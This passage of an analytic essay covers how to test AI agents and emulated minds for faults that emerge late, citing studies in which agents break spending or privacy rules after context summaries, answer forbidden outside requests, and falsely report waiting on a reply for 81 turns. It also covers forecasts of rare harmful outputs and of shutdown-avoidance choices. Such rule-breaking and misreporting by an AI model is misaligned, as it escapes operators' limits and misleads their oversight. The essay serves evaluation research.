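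Two of the models broke the rule in 59 per cent of episodes after a summary, while GLM-5.1 never did in the main test. But GLM-5.1's good record depended on its own summaries. In a separate test, it broke the rules 7 per cent of the time with its own summary and 53 per cent of the time with one written by a DeepSeek model. A canary copy would therefore have to run with the same surrounding software as the population, since a change in that software can create a fault that the canary never had.

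The increase in violations also depended on the type of rule. Violations of arbitrary company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, rose from zero to 50 per cent. Violations of safety norms that the models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only six percentage points. A trial that tested only for serious misconduct would have looked much more reassuring than one that tested ordinary rules.

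Violations also increased with repeated summaries, from zero to 78 per cent after four rounds. A constant risk of about 32 per cent per round would produce the same total, but two endpoints are not enough to tell whether the risk was constant. Four rounds is early in a long run, because software that summarised after every 20,000 new tokens would do so about a thousand times in 20 million.

Chen's remedy is to copy the rule word for word back into the history after every summary. This reduced violations to zero in all seven models and took about 47 tokens each time. In a separate test with three of the models, the agents still completed 99 per cent of the actions the rules allowed. The remedy works only for rules that someone can state explicitly, so it would not preserve an unwritten habit or attitude.

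An agent that has lost a rule may still behave well until it has a chance to break it. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Missing Boundary*, using 1,800 simulated runs with five models. They varied whether the agent's summary left out the limits on its authority and whether the software made a forbidden action available. The agent always had a permitted way to do its job. Either condition alone led to few violations, but together they led to violations in 55 per cent of runs in one set of tasks and 62 per cent in another. In a further comparison, the violation rate was 87 per cent when summaries omitted the limits and zero when they kept them.

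Ying and colleagues removed the limits on purpose, so their figures do not measure how often agents lose them in ordinary use. Their results do show that examiners may miss a fault that has already developed if they only watch a canary at its normal work. The examiners would also need to give it chances to misbehave.

### Very long conversations

Agents can also stop following rules that are still in their context window. Chen cites a study by Gamage (2026), *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, which found that prohibitions lose their effect as a conversation gets longer. Gamage suggests this happens because the model's attention is spread over more text. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an email agent that was instructed from the start never to respond to requests from outside its organisation.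 After hundreds of turns of routine internal mail, it answered a polite outside inquiry, although the instruction was still in its context window.

One incident doesn't show how common such lapses are, and there is little research on the question. Chen, Wang and Qu collected 1,419 papers in their first search of the literature on long-running agents, but only ten were mainly about the theory of why agents fail, how reliability changes with length, or how to oversee an agent that runs for a long time.

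Wang, Bai and colleagues built a test called HORIZON to measure how AI agents' success changes as tasks get longer. They lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks together, and collected over 3,100 runs. Success held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very little lengthening for websites and robots, and later for operating systems and databases. The published curves are for two 2025 models, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

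Small errors that compound would explain part of this. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and one error ruins the task, an agent completes 90 per cent of ten-step tasks but only 37 per cent of hundred-step tasks. This is a constant hazard rate (*k* = 1), under which success falls fastest at the start. A plateau followed by a steep drop looks more like a hazard that rises during the task. However, HORIZON's longer tasks are also more complicated, and HORIZON did not observe agents doing the same work for longer, so the drop may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than how long the agent had been running.

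The breaking point also changes from one model to the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a person, has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If copied minds also varied this much, an operator would have to find the breaking point again for each new template.

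### Runs that derail

Some breakdowns seem to depend more on a single mistake than on the length of the run. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine business, and a second agent handles physical jobs such as restocking. The individual decisions are simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the machine well in its best run, but its shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. In that run, the model acted as though its orders had arrived when they had not, so its instructions to restock the machine failed. It then searched for a support team that did not exist, sent emails about an imminent business failure and announced that the business was closing. One successful run would therefore have been poor evidence about the next.

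According to Wang, Wen and colleagues, every model in the test had runs that derailed because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up, which counts against the explanation that the agents simply ran out of room. In *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test in which agents manage a network of machines, four of five agents did worse than a simple rule-based stock-control program. That result concerns overall performance rather than sudden collapse, but it suggests that agents still had difficulty running even a simple business for a long time.

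A small mistake can persist because nothing prompts the agent to check it. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some files. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking up his address, and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for his reply.

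The same researchers had an AI model examine 95 failed runs from six systems and record where each fault began. The median fault began 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67 per cent of the run. This suggests a long delay, but the method exaggerates it because the researchers dated each failure to the agent's final output or the end of the run, so most failures had to come late.

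The more useful finding for canary trials is that evidence of the error often appeared much sooner. In 72 per cent of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. Examiners who read a canary's history closely might therefore find a fault before it causes a failure. But the study covered only failed runs. If successful runs contain similar contradictions, examiners would also raise many false alarms.

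### Decay, thresholds and derailment in a short trial

Chance derailment, a sudden threshold and steady decay each need a different trial. Suppose an operator has 300 copy-days for testing and wants to detect one of three faults. The first gives every copy a 1 per cent chance of derailing each day. The second is a counter that fills on day 100. The third reduces a copy's task completion rate, initially 90 per cent, by 0.1 percentage points each day. These numbers are illustrative, and the table treats each fault separately.

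| Trial | Chance of seeing a derailment | Chance of seeing the counter fill | Fall in success rate by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 copies for 1 day | 95% | 0% | 0.1 points |
| 10 copies for 30 days | 95% | 0% | 3 points |
| 1 copy for 300 days | 95% | 100% | 30 points |

For independent copies, derailments and the full counter follow the earlier patterns for a constant hazard rate and a threshold.

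Steady decay is in principle visible from the start, but it is hard to measure in a short trial. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90 to 87 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the operator would need about 1,800 tasks at the start of the trial and another 1,800 at the end. Ten copies could each do 180 of the tasks at the start and 180 at the end. Detecting a fall of a tenth of a percentage point would take about 1.4 million tasks at the start and as many again at the end.

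Once the operator has measured the decline, they can extend it in a straight line to predict that success will fall to 50 per cent on day 400. This forecast is reliable only if the decline continues at the same rate. The Patriot's error grew at a constant rate for a known arithmetical reason, but nobody has established a similar rule for agents.

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) projects how groups of agents gradually decay, using 847 simulated workflows rather than measurements of working agents. In the simulation, drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and the success rate is 87 per cent for stable systems but 51 per cent for drifted ones. A stability score falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions during the first hundred and by 0.19 per 50 between the 300th and the 400th. If real agents behaved like this, a forecast from the first hundred interactions would underestimate the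 later rate of decline by more than half.

Real faults can also combine these patterns. In Chen's experiment, the danger began at a threshold, the first summary, and whether the rule survived after that depended partly on chance. An agent in *Vending-Bench* could not misjudge a delivery until it had ordered something. A short trial is more informative if it includes at least one of each event that might start a fault. For a copied mind, these might include a restart from a saved state, a move to new hardware or a change of job. This list is a guess, and some faults might develop only after long experience.

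## How a mind might fail after decades or centuries of experience

Long experience might damage the mind itself in a brain emulation, unlike in a present AI agent. Anything the emulation left out of the original brain might also damage it. The evidence on such failures comes from old software, artificial neural networks, brain models that cover a few minutes, and philosophical argument.

### Rigidity

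Hanson guesses that emulated minds will last only a few subjective centuries before employers have to replace them with copies of fresh scans of young humans. He bases this on a general view of how complicated things decay. An owner can keep a car going almost indefinitely by replacing worn parts, but firms, large programs and brains have parts that depend on one another in complex ways. When such a system adapts to new conditions, the changes can rarely be swapped out later as separate parts, and each adaptation tends to make the next one harder.

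Hanson's prediction for minds corresponds to a *k* above 1 in the Weibull formula, but he gives no measurement to support his figure of a few centuries.

The computer scientist Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, objected that much old software has become more flexible with revision. Linux began as a system for one type of personal computer, but it now runs much of the internet and its core underlies Android phones. By 2015 more than 14,000 programmers had contributed over 20 million lines to that core. Lemire credits modularity: a fault in the sound usually lies in a few thousand lines of sound code, so nobody has to understand the whole. If Hanson were right, researchers should be able to measure a program's age, and heavily revised programs should age faster than neglected ones. Lemire believes the reverse is true. He adds that old people's minds suffer from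 dying neurons, inflammation and failing hormones, which need not affect an artificial mind.

Almost a year later, Hanson replied in *Why Does Software Rot?* by distinguishing architecture from content. Content is whatever people can add or change without disturbing the rest of a system, and architecture is everything else. As content accumulates, the architecture it depends on becomes harder to change. On this view, Linux lasted because its core design suited a stable problem. When a problem needs a different design, engineers usually have to start again, and Hanson thinks this happens far too often to be explained by young programmers' taste for fresh code, as Lemire had proposed.

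Hanson's reply is hard to test because a defender can always say that an old system stayed flexible because its architecture suited the problem. A fair test would require identifying the architecture in advance, which nobody can yet do for a brain. But Lemire's examples are also a selected group. Most programs attract few users, so Linux is an unusual success, and thousands of people who can read its code maintain it. An emulated mind would have no such maintainers if Hanson is right that nobody will understand emulated brains well enough to reorganise them.

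Hanson accepts that generalist species are a clear exception to his rule, because they have kept adapting for immense periods. If all species lost adaptability at a similar rate, life would have become steadily worse at coping with change, and eventually only species from a few unchanging refuges would have survived. Hanson doubts that evolution found a way to prevent decay with little sacrifice, because it would then probably have used the same method to make individual animals that do not age. He thinks it more likely that these species sacrifice a lot to stay adaptable. An emulated mind seems closer to an individual animal than to a species, so the exception gives little reason to expect that such a mind would stay adaptable.

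This kind of rigidity would develop gradually and depend on exposure, meaning how many changes a mind has had to adapt to. A copy that kept one job for three centuries might last longer than a copy that changed profession every decade. Lemire also describes a problem that depends on calendar time, in which an old program stops working because the systems around it have changed and nobody has updated it. Either problem could make a mind struggle with new work. To tell them apart, examiners could give the same unfamiliar task to the old copy and to a young copy started from the template. If only the old copy struggles, its experience is the more likely cause.

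### Losing the ability to learn

Researchers have made a similar comparison with artificial neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths, called weights, of many connections. A network that has already learned a great deal sometimes becomes worse at learning anything new. This is called loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting because the network may still perform well on what it knows.

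In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave image-recognition networks thousands of small tasks in a row. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. It went through a set of 1,200 pictures 250 times, and the researchers then tested it on 200 new ones. The difficulty of the tasks stayed the same, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

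On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88 per cent of the new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, a far simpler model, and sometimes worse. With well-chosen settings, performance typically rose before it fell, so a short trial would have shown the network improving.

In a second experiment, the researchers taught a network five kinds of image, then ten, and so on up to a hundred, and compared it at each stage with a network trained from scratch on the same images. The experienced network was more accurate at first, but it began to fall behind after 40 kinds, and by the end it was 5 per cent less accurate than the fresh one.

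The collapse was more severe in a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk by trial and reward. Its performance improved for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed, even when it repeated the same task on a floor that never changed. After 20 million steps, it failed every attempt.

Dohare and colleagues also found remedies. L2 regularisation pulls the weights towards zero so that they do not keep growing. The researchers' own method, continual backpropagation, also resets a few of the least-used units to random values as the network learns. In the experiment with a hundred kinds of image, it reset roughly one unit in the last layer every 200 updates and eliminated the decline in the network's ability to learn. The decline is therefore not inevitable in artificial networks. No one knows whether resetting units would be safe in an emulated brain, because a unit that looks idle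 might hold a rarely used memory.

These networks were small, and developers of language models have mostly avoided the problem by freezing the weights before release. In *Can Scale Save Us from Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the problem in eight language models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters (adjustable values), not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned and discarded the copy.

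All eight models eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese, although the effect was fairly small. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models, but only after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. A trial of that model could have run for 280 billion tokens without showing any decline. The researchers fitted the onset to a formula:

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269,

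where *P* is the number of parameters and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling the size of a model delays the onset by about 77 per cent, so larger models last longer but still decline.

For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This extrapolates to three times the size of the largest model tested, but it fits earlier evidence. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer initial training can make models harder to adapt afterwards. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, the effect appeared in that study in billion-parameter models after more than 2 trillion tokens, but there was no consistent sign of it in models seven times larger after 2 trillion.

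Such figures can't be converted into years of a human-like life. Someone who read 100,000 tokens a day would take about 49,000 years to read 1.8 trillion, but people learn language from far less text than these models do, and they also learn from many things other than text.

The kind of experience matters as well as the amount. Most experiments switch abruptly from one task to the next. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested whether this switching itself causes the loss of plasticity. They blended each task into the next, for instance by adding a growing share of the new examples, and found that networks then kept their plasticity for longer. They argue that a sudden change can leave a network's weights where small adjustments do not lead to a good solution, while a slow change lets the weights follow the solution as it moves.

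Gradual change may only postpone the loss, however. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained three of their smaller models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and all three still declined. The model with 27 million parameters became worse than at its first test after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when it learned the languages in turn. A canary copy that moved quickly through unrelated jobs might therefore lose its ability to learn sooner than copies whose work changed slowly, giving a false alarm about them, while a canary with an unusually steady life could give false reassurance.

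A warning sign inside the network would help examiners predict the loss. Dohare and colleagues found that many units became dormant as their networks declined, but this sign proved unreliable in the language models. The model with 12 million parameters declined the most of the three examined closely, yet its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. Prakash, He and colleagues report a more promising sign in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. Before a network fails to learn a new task, the error that training is meant to reduce becomes almost flat in most directions, so small changes to the weights no longer reveal how to reduce it. But the researchers measured this at the start of the new task, so it may give little advance notice.

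If human-like minds lose plasticity in the same way, the loss would grow with exposure to things worth learning, which for a copy in steady work would roughly match subjective time. The loss would probably be gradual and come after a period of improvement. It could stay hidden for decades in a job that never changes, because a mind that has stopped learning can still do what it already knows. One check, based on the Vietnamese test, would be to teach something new to a copy branched from a recent saved state and to another branched from a much younger state, then compare how well they learn it. Discarding a branch afterwards was harmless with a language model but might not be with a person.

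Brains learn by a different method from these networks, and people keep learning for many decades. The experiments show that a learning system can fail in this way without physical wear, but not at what age a copied human mind would fail.

### Slow processes that an emulation leaves out

An emulation could also fail because it lacks something that kept the original brain healthy. Neurons signal within milliseconds, but other brain processes are much slower. For example, neural activity switches genes on and off, which can lead neurons to form new connections and remove unused ones. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that brain processes range from less than a millisecond to the days or years over which people learn.

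Present models include few of the slow processes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that most models leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how neurons respond, and that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Schons argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* that any adequate model must include modulatory systems such as hormones and changes in the brain's wiring, and finds that no existing model has all the necessary parts.

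The most ambitious human-scale attempt, made at Fudan University in China in 2024, simulated 86 billion neurons with wiring estimated from a brain scan. According to Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, it took about ten hours on some 14,000 processors to simulate five minutes of brain activity. At that speed, 1/120 of real time, one subjective year would take 120 calendar years.

A short test can easily fail to show that an emulation lacks a slow process. Modellers adjust an emulation until it matches recordings of a real brain, then check it against further recordings. Recordings that cover much of a brain in single-neuron detail usually last minutes or hours. Suppose a hormone rises and falls over a year. Its level barely changes in two hours, so a model that treats it as fixed will match a two-hour recording about as well as a model that lets it vary. Recording more neurons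 would do little to distinguish the two models. Researchers would have to record for months, or change the hormone level deliberately and watch the response.

If the missing process is one that corrects small errors, the fault could grow faster and faster. For example, an imbalance in the emulated brain might start at one millionth of the level that would disable it and double every month. After three months it would reach eight millionths, which no test of behaviour would detect. After ten months it would be at 0.1 per cent, and after twenty it would pass the disabling level. These numbers are invented, but Schons notes that existing brain models can become chaotic unless someone intervenes. At speed factor 100, a canary copy would live through the twenty months in about six days.

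Linssen and Koene suggest running a first set of tests directly after the upload, when any difference from the original is more likely to come from the emulation than from the new life. Losing a biological body might itself change someone's personality, needs and goals. Early testing is a sensible way to find errors in the copying, but it cannot find errors that develop slowly. Linssen and Koene also mention that a long run at too low a level of detail could damage the model. If such damage appeared five years later, examiners would find it hard to say whether the emulation was faulty or the person had changed.

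The timing of these faults would depend on subjective time, provided that the emulation's internal processes all speed up together. The faults might appear as a steady drift or, as in the example of the imbalance, as a sudden breakdown after a long quiet period. Choosing a healthier person to scan would not help much, because every template made by the same method would lack the same process.

### Full memories and unprecedented ages

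A mind that lives long enough might run out of room for new memories. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) cites Thomas Landauer's review of experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and music. People in these experiments never learned and later remembered more than about two bits per second for any extended period. Someone who learned at that rate for twelve hours a day would accumulate about 3 billion bits in a century, less than a compact disc holds.

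Minsky compares Landauer's estimate of how much people learn with the brain's roughly hundred trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. If each synapse held one bit, the brain could hold about 3 million years of learning. If it used 10,000 synapses for every bit it could reliably recall, it would fill up in about 320 years. Nobody knows how many synapses the brain uses per bit, and Landauer's estimate covers only what people could recall in tests, which leaves out much of what goes into a skill such as skiing. Minsky guesses that brains could perhaps keep learning for several more centuries.

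A full memory need not cause a sudden failure. Lemire points out that people forget what they rarely use, and that a good search method does not slow down in proportion to the amount stored. An old mind might therefore lose one memory for each new one it keeps. When it reached this limit would depend on how much it had learned, and it would probably then forget at a gradually increasing rate. That could still be serious if the mind lost an early memory that its habits or loyalties depended on.

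Human lives offer no evidence about how a mind works after centuries of experience. Minsky notes that survival curves from different periods all seem to end near 115 years. Data on people in their eighties and nineties are also of limited use, because their bodies have aged as they gained experience. Lemire puts the chance of dementia at age 90 at about one in three, but we can't infer from this how a brain with ninety years of experience would work if its cells had not aged.

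This gap could matter early in a template's life. Hanson expects most emulated minds to be near their peak productivity, at a subjective age of fifty or more. A copy started at fifty would pass the oldest human ages after about seventy more subjective years, which would take less than a calendar month at speed factor 1,000. After that, only an older copy could provide evidence of what happens next.

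### Boredom

Even a mind with sound memory and learning might lose its reasons to go on. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that an endless life would become intolerable. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who took an elixir that has kept her at age 42 for three hundred years. She has become cold and indifferent, and she dies after refusing another dose.

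Williams held that people go on living largely because of what he called categorical desires, which give them a reason to stay alive, such as the wish to finish a book or raise a child. A person with a fixed character has a limited range of such desires and will satisfy or exhaust them all given endless time. After that, nothing that happens can matter to her in a new way. Her character might change enough to give her new desires, but Williams doubted that she would have reason to look forward to that future as her own.

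John Martin Fischer replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) that some pleasures do not run out. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that she can may never want to do it again, but people return to good food, music, friendship or prayer throughout their lives, and the pleasure comes back if they leave enough time between occasions. Fischer also pointed out that people accept large changes of character within an ordinary life without thinking they have become someone else.

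Fischer's reply shows that Williams has not proved boredom to be inevitable. Whether a particular person would grow bored after two hundred years is a separate, empirical question, and Williams does not say when boredom would set in. Both halves of the dilemma matter to an operator, because a bored copy may stop working, and a copy that has escaped boredom by changing its character may no longer be the mind the operator tested and chose. Either change would presumably be gradual. It would depend on how much subjective time the copy had lived through and on what it had experienced, since repetitive work might use up a mind's interests sooner than a varied life would.

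The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, imagines how working conditions might affect copied minds. It is written as an encyclopaedia article about the first human brain scan that a computer could run, which companies copy and put to work without the consent of the man who was scanned. With ideal care, the copies develop dementia at a subjective age of 59, but under heavy workloads they suffer serious mental illness within one or two subjective years. These numbers are fictional, but if real copies differed even a tenth as much, a well-treated canary would still be healthy when overworked copies began to fail, so it would give no warning.

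## Failures that wait for a rare trigger

A mind could carry a fault from its first day that does nothing until a rare event triggers it. An emulated mind might, for instance, panic uncontrollably in a situation that the original person never met. A longer life matters only because it brings more chances to meet the trigger, so testing many copies can make up for a short trial, as it can with any constant hazard rate.

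### A one-in-a-million conversation

Suppose one conversation in a million makes a copied mind fail. A canary copy that holds 100,000 conversations has about a 9.5 per cent chance of meeting the trigger (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000). A population of copies that holds a billion conversations a day meets it about 1,000 times a day, and the first failure comes after a minute and a half on average.

Running the canary for longer helps only a little. At forty conversations a day and 250 working days a year, it would hold 400,000 conversations in a forty-year career, which gives it a 33 per cent chance of meeting the trigger. A 95 per cent chance requires about three million conversations, which 1,200 young copies could hold in three months.

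Canaries can easily miss a rare trigger that the whole population, with its billion conversations a day, will meet often. To have a 95 per cent chance of meeting a trigger that strikes the population once a day, the canaries would need three billion conversations, as many as the population has in three days. An operator might accept one failure a day if each harms only one caller, but not if a single failure could be catastrophic.

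Developers of language models already face this problem. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect events that nobody saw during development to become prominent once the public uses a model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) focuses on probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which take too much computation to estimate by running the model and counting failures.

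### Forecasting from near misses

A trial without failures may still contain near misses. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that produced a safe answer in the trial might produce a dangerous one later. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such near misses to predict failures too rare to appear in the trial.

They define a query's elicitation probability, *p*, as the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If testers ask the same question 1,000 times and get dangerous instructions three times, *p* is about 0.003. They then convert each probability into a score:

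*ψ* = −log(−log *p*).

The score rises with *p*. With natural logarithms, it is −2.63 when *p* is one in a million and 0.37 when *p* is one half. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the trial and compare each with the share of trial queries that scored at least as high. If *S*(*ψ*) is the share of queries scoring above *ψ*, they fit the straight line

log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*.

To forecast the worst of *n* queries, they extend the line to where *S* is 1/*n*. The score there is *ψ* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, which they convert back into a probability.

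The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values follows one of three kinds of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, log *S* falls in a nearly straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume this kind and give reasons to expect it, but they don't prove it.

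In the following invented example, the trial supplies the first two rows and the line supplies the rest.

| How rare the query is | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

The score rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. In this example, a trial of 1,000 queries would probably produce no failures, but it would predict that the worst query in a million fails about one time in fifteen.

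To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For four Anthropic models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

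Some of the other forecasts were very far off, since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. Forecasts from larger trials were more accurate, and those that used 900 queries to predict results for 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86 per cent of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one sentence or keyword, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same dangerous information.

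Copied minds would do many different jobs, and another experiment by Jones and colleagues is closer to that situation. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions that gave a model various jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the trial had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when an operator most needs a forecast. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does in open-ended work.

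Jones and colleagues' forecasts covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the trial. The population holds 10,000 times as many conversations in a day as the canary's 100,000, and more than three million times as many in a year. They think the line could extend that far, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

An operator could estimate *p* for a copied mind by restarting it many times from the same saved state, repeating the same conversation with different random numbers each time, and counting the failures. This idea is inferred from language models, and it would work only if near misses in a mind also become more common in a regular way.

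### Kinds of query that the trial lacks

The forecast also assumes that trial and deployment queries come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of query is as likely in the trial as in deployment. Jones and colleagues note that developers can partly ensure this by collecting queries from early users, but that this does not account for changes over time. Such changes seem almost certain for a mind that will work for decades.

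Even if a small trial draws its queries from the same distribution as the deployment, it can miss a rare kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous prompt that occurs once in a hundred million. A trial of a million prompts has a 99 per cent chance of missing it, while a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred such prompts. If the model's scores on common prompts do little to predict its scores on the rare kind, no forecast from common prompts alone can be accurate.

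They also tested the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in an existing collection. For each prompt, they calculated the probability that the model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This is more worrying than the 34 per cent in the original experiments, where one language model had written all the queries on a topic from the same instructions, so they were probably more alike. However, the test covers only one collection of prompts and one mild kind of failure.

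Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small trial and a large deployment, forecast the deployment results from the trial results, and trained the model to reduce the forecasting error. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60 and reduced the worst failures. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of about three.

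The training needs a large sample that already includes the rare kind of task, so it cannot prepare a model for a kind nobody has collected. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer. To make a copied mind easier to test, the operator would have to alter the template, which may not be possible if Hanson is right that people will be able to make only limited tweaks to emulated brains.

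### Making rare responses more common

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measure the risk of a single query more efficiently. They first put 313 harmful requests to five small models, without trying to get round the safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74 per cent of the requests.

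Sampling 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, collect answers from that version, and correct for the fact that it misbehaves too often. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it. If *q*(*x*) is the probability that the unsafe version gives answer *x*, and *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original does, the estimated risk from *k* answers is

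(1/*k*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the harmful answers.

For example, suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 100,000. The unsafe version gives it 10,000 times as often, so testers count each appearance as one ten-thousandth of a failure. In 500 answers from the unsafe version, they would see it about fifty times and correctly estimate the original's risk at about one in 100,000. They would almost certainly not see it in 500 answers from the original.

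The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a risk of around one in 10,000. Plain sampling would have only a 5 per cent chance of producing even one such failure in 500 answers.

Angell and colleagues also used the method to test how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For the model Phi-4, one rephrasing of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 per cent. A canary could therefore discuss a dangerous subject many times without encountering the wording that triggers the fault.

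Testers can use importance sampling to measure the risk of queries they already have, and the straight-line forecast to predict the risk of queries they have not seen. Angell and colleagues combined the two, using 30 per cent of their rephrased requests to predict the worst risk among the remaining 70 per cent. The predictions were accurate, but the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and contained rephrasings of the same requests.

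Importance sampling would be hard to apply to an emulated mind. A language model assigns a known probability to every word it produces, but nobody knows how to calculate the probability that a brain would give a particular answer. Angell and colleagues also tested only single exchanges. And the operator would have to deliberately create a mind prone to causing harm, which might wrong that mind and endanger others. Even for language models, Schwarzer and Niekum caution that causing many severe failures on purpose during a test may be dangerous.

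### Dates and clocks

A date can also trigger a failure, and it affects the whole population at once. Many twentieth-century programs stored only the last two digits of the year. In *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, Dodaro (1998) told the US Congress on behalf of GAO that such programs could not distinguish 2000 from 1900 and might miscalculate anything that depended on the date. A program could run correctly for thirty years and then fail when 2000 began.

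Running such a program faster would not have brought the date any closer, so testers had to set the clock forward instead.

ADTmag's *The next step* (2001) describes three ways to test software with a future date. Engineers could set the date forward on a separate computer, reserve part of a large computer for the tests, or use software that intercepted a program's requests for the date and returned a false one. ESJ's *The Need for Year 2000 Testing* (1999) describes using false dates as much simpler than changing the real clock, which required coordination among testers and caused trouble with licences. The computer maker Digital told its customers to back up their data, disconnect the test machine from the network, run the tests and then restore the original state.

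The tests found real faults. Dodaro reported that the Pentagon's Global Command Control System, which gives commanders a shared picture of the battlefield, failed when testers moved its date to 2000. According to NRC's *Briefing on Y2K* (1999), a US nuclear plant simulated the turn of the century after engineers had made their corrections, and the test knocked out the plant's safety display for five hours. The plant kept running on its other indicators, and the failure did not affect the systems that protect the reactor. Still, it shows why Digital advised against testing on a machine in use.

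GAO's *Defense Computers* (1999) lists four military communications systems that the Pentagon said it could not test under year-2000 conditions because of safety, security or operational needs.

*Nuclear Plants Sail Smoothly Through Y2K*, published by EHS Today, reports that at least seven of the 103 US commercial reactors had minor faults on the night of the Y2K rollover. All the faults were in support systems rather than plant operations or safety devices, and rebooting fixed most of them. This fits the view that the preparations worked, though there was no comparison group of unprepared reactors.

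Moving the clock forward without changing the dates in the data could give false results. ADTmag describes a credit-card program tested in 1998 with the date set to January 2000. Its files contain no payments after March 1998, so the program marks every customer as overdue. The remedy is to add the same number of days to every date in the files.

Tests of a copied mind would have the same difficulty. If examiners told a canary that the year was twenty years later than it remembered, the canary would notice that it had no memories of those years, and it might react to the gap rather than to the date. A faster canary would partly solve this. If its calendar advances with its subjective time, it will have twenty years of memories by the future date, although the examiners would still have to invent the news.

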